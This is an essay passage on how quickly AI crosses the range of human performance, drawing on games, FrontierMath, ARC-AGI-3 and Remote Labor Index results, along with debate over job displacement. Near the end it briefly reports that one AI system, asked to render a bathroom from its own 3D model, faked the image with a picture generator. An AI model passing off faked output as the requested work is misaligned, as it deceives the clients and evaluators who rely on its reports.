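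Other crossings were shorter. Korzekwa (2020) estimates about 21 years for StarCraft, a strategy video game. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from untrained to trained human performance at sorting ImageNet photographs. This is only part of the human range, and training improves people much more at some tasks than at others. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best, but AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

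### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once expected machines to cross the human range very quickly. He argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, because all human brains have nearly the same design. In his view, the two seem far apart only because people compare humans with one another. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of an AI that takes ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, but might then reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

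Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that the similarity of people's brains is weak evidence about how hard it is to build a better one. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can barely move. A slow one may have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Someone who has built a car from scratch that is only as fast as the broken one can't catch up with the fast ones that quickly. Similarly, less able people may have the same good brain design as everyone else, but with more faults in it. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard the design was to improve.

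This argument shows that similar brains are not a reason to expect a quick crossing, but it does not show that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that differences between people reveal little about how hard it is to improve AI, but it offers separate evidence that the range is wide. For example, the best researchers in a laboratory are often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. Programs took decades to cross the range in board games, which is more direct evidence for a slow crossing, though AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently.

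Alexander found both sides persuasive and tried several ways to reconcile them. Grace's argument about mutations explains why people differ, but he thought it left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap in intelligence between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

He next considered whether brains might be specialised for other things and play chess only in a roundabout way. He compared this to a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked to *Minecraft*. She can build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it will be extremely slow. If most people play chess this way, the worst players may be close to the worst possible, and a machine would have to cross almost the whole scale to get from them to the champion. This idea predicts that machines will cross the human range quickly on tasks that suit the brain well. Driving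 seemed to be a counterexample, because self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. Driverless taxis have since gone into service in several cities, but only well over a decade after the first successful prototypes.

Alexander also considered the possibility that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and only the average falls in the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice. The uneven abilities of current AI systems make this explanation more plausible now than when he wrote. He still found it odd that the average landed in the human range so often. A commenter on Slate Star Codex suggested that we notice only the close contests, since nobody holds a match between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets.

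Finally, Alexander considered whether people might be so far ahead of other animals that even the differences between people are large. Suppose a chimpanzee scores 20 on an intelligence scale, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI starting at zero and gaining 4 points a year would match the chimpanzee after 5 years and the village idiot after 12.5, but would need another 37.5 to match Einstein. This fits AI's slow progress in games. It is also worrying, because evolution produced this lead quickly, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

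Nobody can test these numbers, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Alexander tried a measure that compares brain size with body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people if one divides the scores (5 times against 3), but smaller if one subtracts them (2 points against 5). In the forum thread *how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one participant suggests that people will seem to differ more at specifically human activities, such as programming, than at things animals also do, such as navigating a maze. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a single scale places a narrow AI below people even if the AI beats them at its one task, because people can do so many other things.

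Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of the village idiot to Einstein's, though he notes that this has been less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Progress may have been slower than he expected partly because language models learn by imitating human writing. This brings them into the human range quickly, but much less of that writing is by geniuses, so there is less to take them through the range. If so, an AI that learned in another way might cross that range faster.

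### Why a benchmark score is a different measure

Some recent AI scores have risen so fast that crossing times of several decades look out of date. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Less than six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

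Neither comparison is perfect. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 with 50 problems and replaced them in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key can make an early score too low. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different software connecting it to the test, which included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The choice of software therefore changed the score by 37 points.

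Even an accurate score does not measure how much of the human range a machine has crossed. Suppose beginners have a skill level of 0, the best person has a level of 100, and machines gain 2 points a year, so they take 50 years to cross the range. On a test of only problems between levels 80 and 84, machines would show no progress for 40 years, then rise from 0% to 100% in two years.

FrontierMath resembles such a test, since beginners and most people with a mathematics degree would score zero on Tier 4. ARC-AGI-3 covers a different part of the range. People can solve all its environments, so a model can go from 0.5% to 62.7% without overtaking them. Go programs had a similar sudden rise at the end of their long progress through the human range. No program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, six months later.

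*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why benchmarks often work this way. Designers tend to choose problems that distinguish new models from older ones rather than from people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for a particular test. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

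Still, AI seems to have crossed the range of human performance much faster in some recent cases. In 2021 OpenAI's best language models got many primary-school word problems wrong. If GPT-6 Astra's result on FrontierMath means it is better than the best people at mathematics questions with checkable answers, language models crossed the human range on such questions in about five years, a tenth of the time programs took in chess. This estimate doesn't cover other parts of mathematics, such as choosing which questions are worth asking.

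*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing machines with working people. It uses 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that took professionals an average of 29 hours each. Human evaluators compare an AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

| Date | Best AI agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
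|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the latest from figures published by Anthropic. Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise its work. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project, while the median price of the human work was $200.

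The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. Models finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music. The projects did not fall on a single scale of difficulty for models, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI has crossed 41.3% of the human range or could do 41.3% of jobs.

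### Can a general machine learn the new jobs too?

The main objection to arguing from history is that each earlier machine did one kind of task. Mazeika and colleagues use the example of the electronic calculator. It replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the other jobs they retrained for, because it lacked their general mental skills. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have many of those skills, so it could also learn jobs that do not exist yet.

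This objection hardly affects the predictions about weaknesses, methods and new uses, which concern what machines do. But it seriously weakens the prediction that displaced workers will find other tasks. People kept using horses for work until motor vehicles could do most of what horses did. People can learn many more jobs than a horse can, but an AI that learned those jobs too would remove that advantage.

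The economist Daniel Susskind makes a related criticism in *A World Without Work* (2020). He argues that machines can do more than routine tasks, because they do not have to copy the way people work and can find their own methods in large amounts of data. Economists used to think machines could not do non-routine tasks, such as driving or diagnosing an illness, because nobody could write down the rules.

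One reply is that today's AI is still too uneven to do every kind of work that people might move into. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do all remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in this and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most professional jobs. In the index's first round of tests, 36% of the agents' results were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. A later AI system had to produce an image of a redesigned bathroom from its own 3D model, but it faked the image with a picture generator.

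Uneven capability protects workers only if the gaps last long enough for them to retrain and then work in the new job. If retraining takes two years and machines can do the new job five years after the worker starts training, the worker gets three years of employment from it. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that some gaps close faster than people can retrain. Physical work and jobs that depend on trust may remain open to people for longer.

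Another reply is that firms adopt new technology slowly. AT&T took almost 60 years to replace all its operators' switchboards. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI, but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth and expected it to add 0.6 over the next three years.

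Slow adoption gives people more time, but it does not make the machines less general. The survey also covers a period when AI agents could complete hardly any freelance projects, so it is weak evidence of what firms will do with more capable agents. Software does not need new cables or telephones in every home, but companies still have to reorganise their work around it, and such reorganisation was a large part of AT&T's difficulty.

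### The machines that history forgets

All five historical cases are successes, and people remember them partly for that reason. Thomas Savery complained about the number of horses a mine needed in order to advertise his own steam pump, but the pump could not safely raise water from great depths, and mines hardly used it. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in less than half the usual time, but few routes could support it, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it since it retired in 2003. Someone who studied only Newcomen's engine and the ordinary jet would conclude that machines that pass an old limit nearly always find a profitable use.

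Crossing times also come from a selective set of tasks. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* covers four games and the diagnosis of an eye disease. Games are easy to study because players have ratings and every match has a result. The average crossing time is also too short because it leaves out tasks that machines haven't finished crossing. Suppose researchers began work on ten tasks in 1960, and machines crossed the human range in five of them after an average of 40 years. If the other five were still unfinished in 2026, after 66 years, the average for all ten would be at least (5 × 40 + 5 × 66)/10 = 53 years.

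The published crossing times could also be too long, since they may leave out tasks at which machines quickly surpassed people. Electronic computers were faster than any person at arithmetic almost as soon as they existed, so there was no long contest to record. AI Impacts mentions arithmetic as a case it had not studied enough to include. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers tested some programs only against experts, which leaves no record of when the programs passed beginners. It is therefore unclear whether the published times are too long or too short for a typical task.

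A fairer sample would include tasks that researchers chose before they knew which ones machines would master. The Remote Labor Index partly does this, because Mazeika and colleagues assembled its projects when the best agent could complete only 2.5% of them. But like other lists of human work, it leaves out tasks that people have never done.
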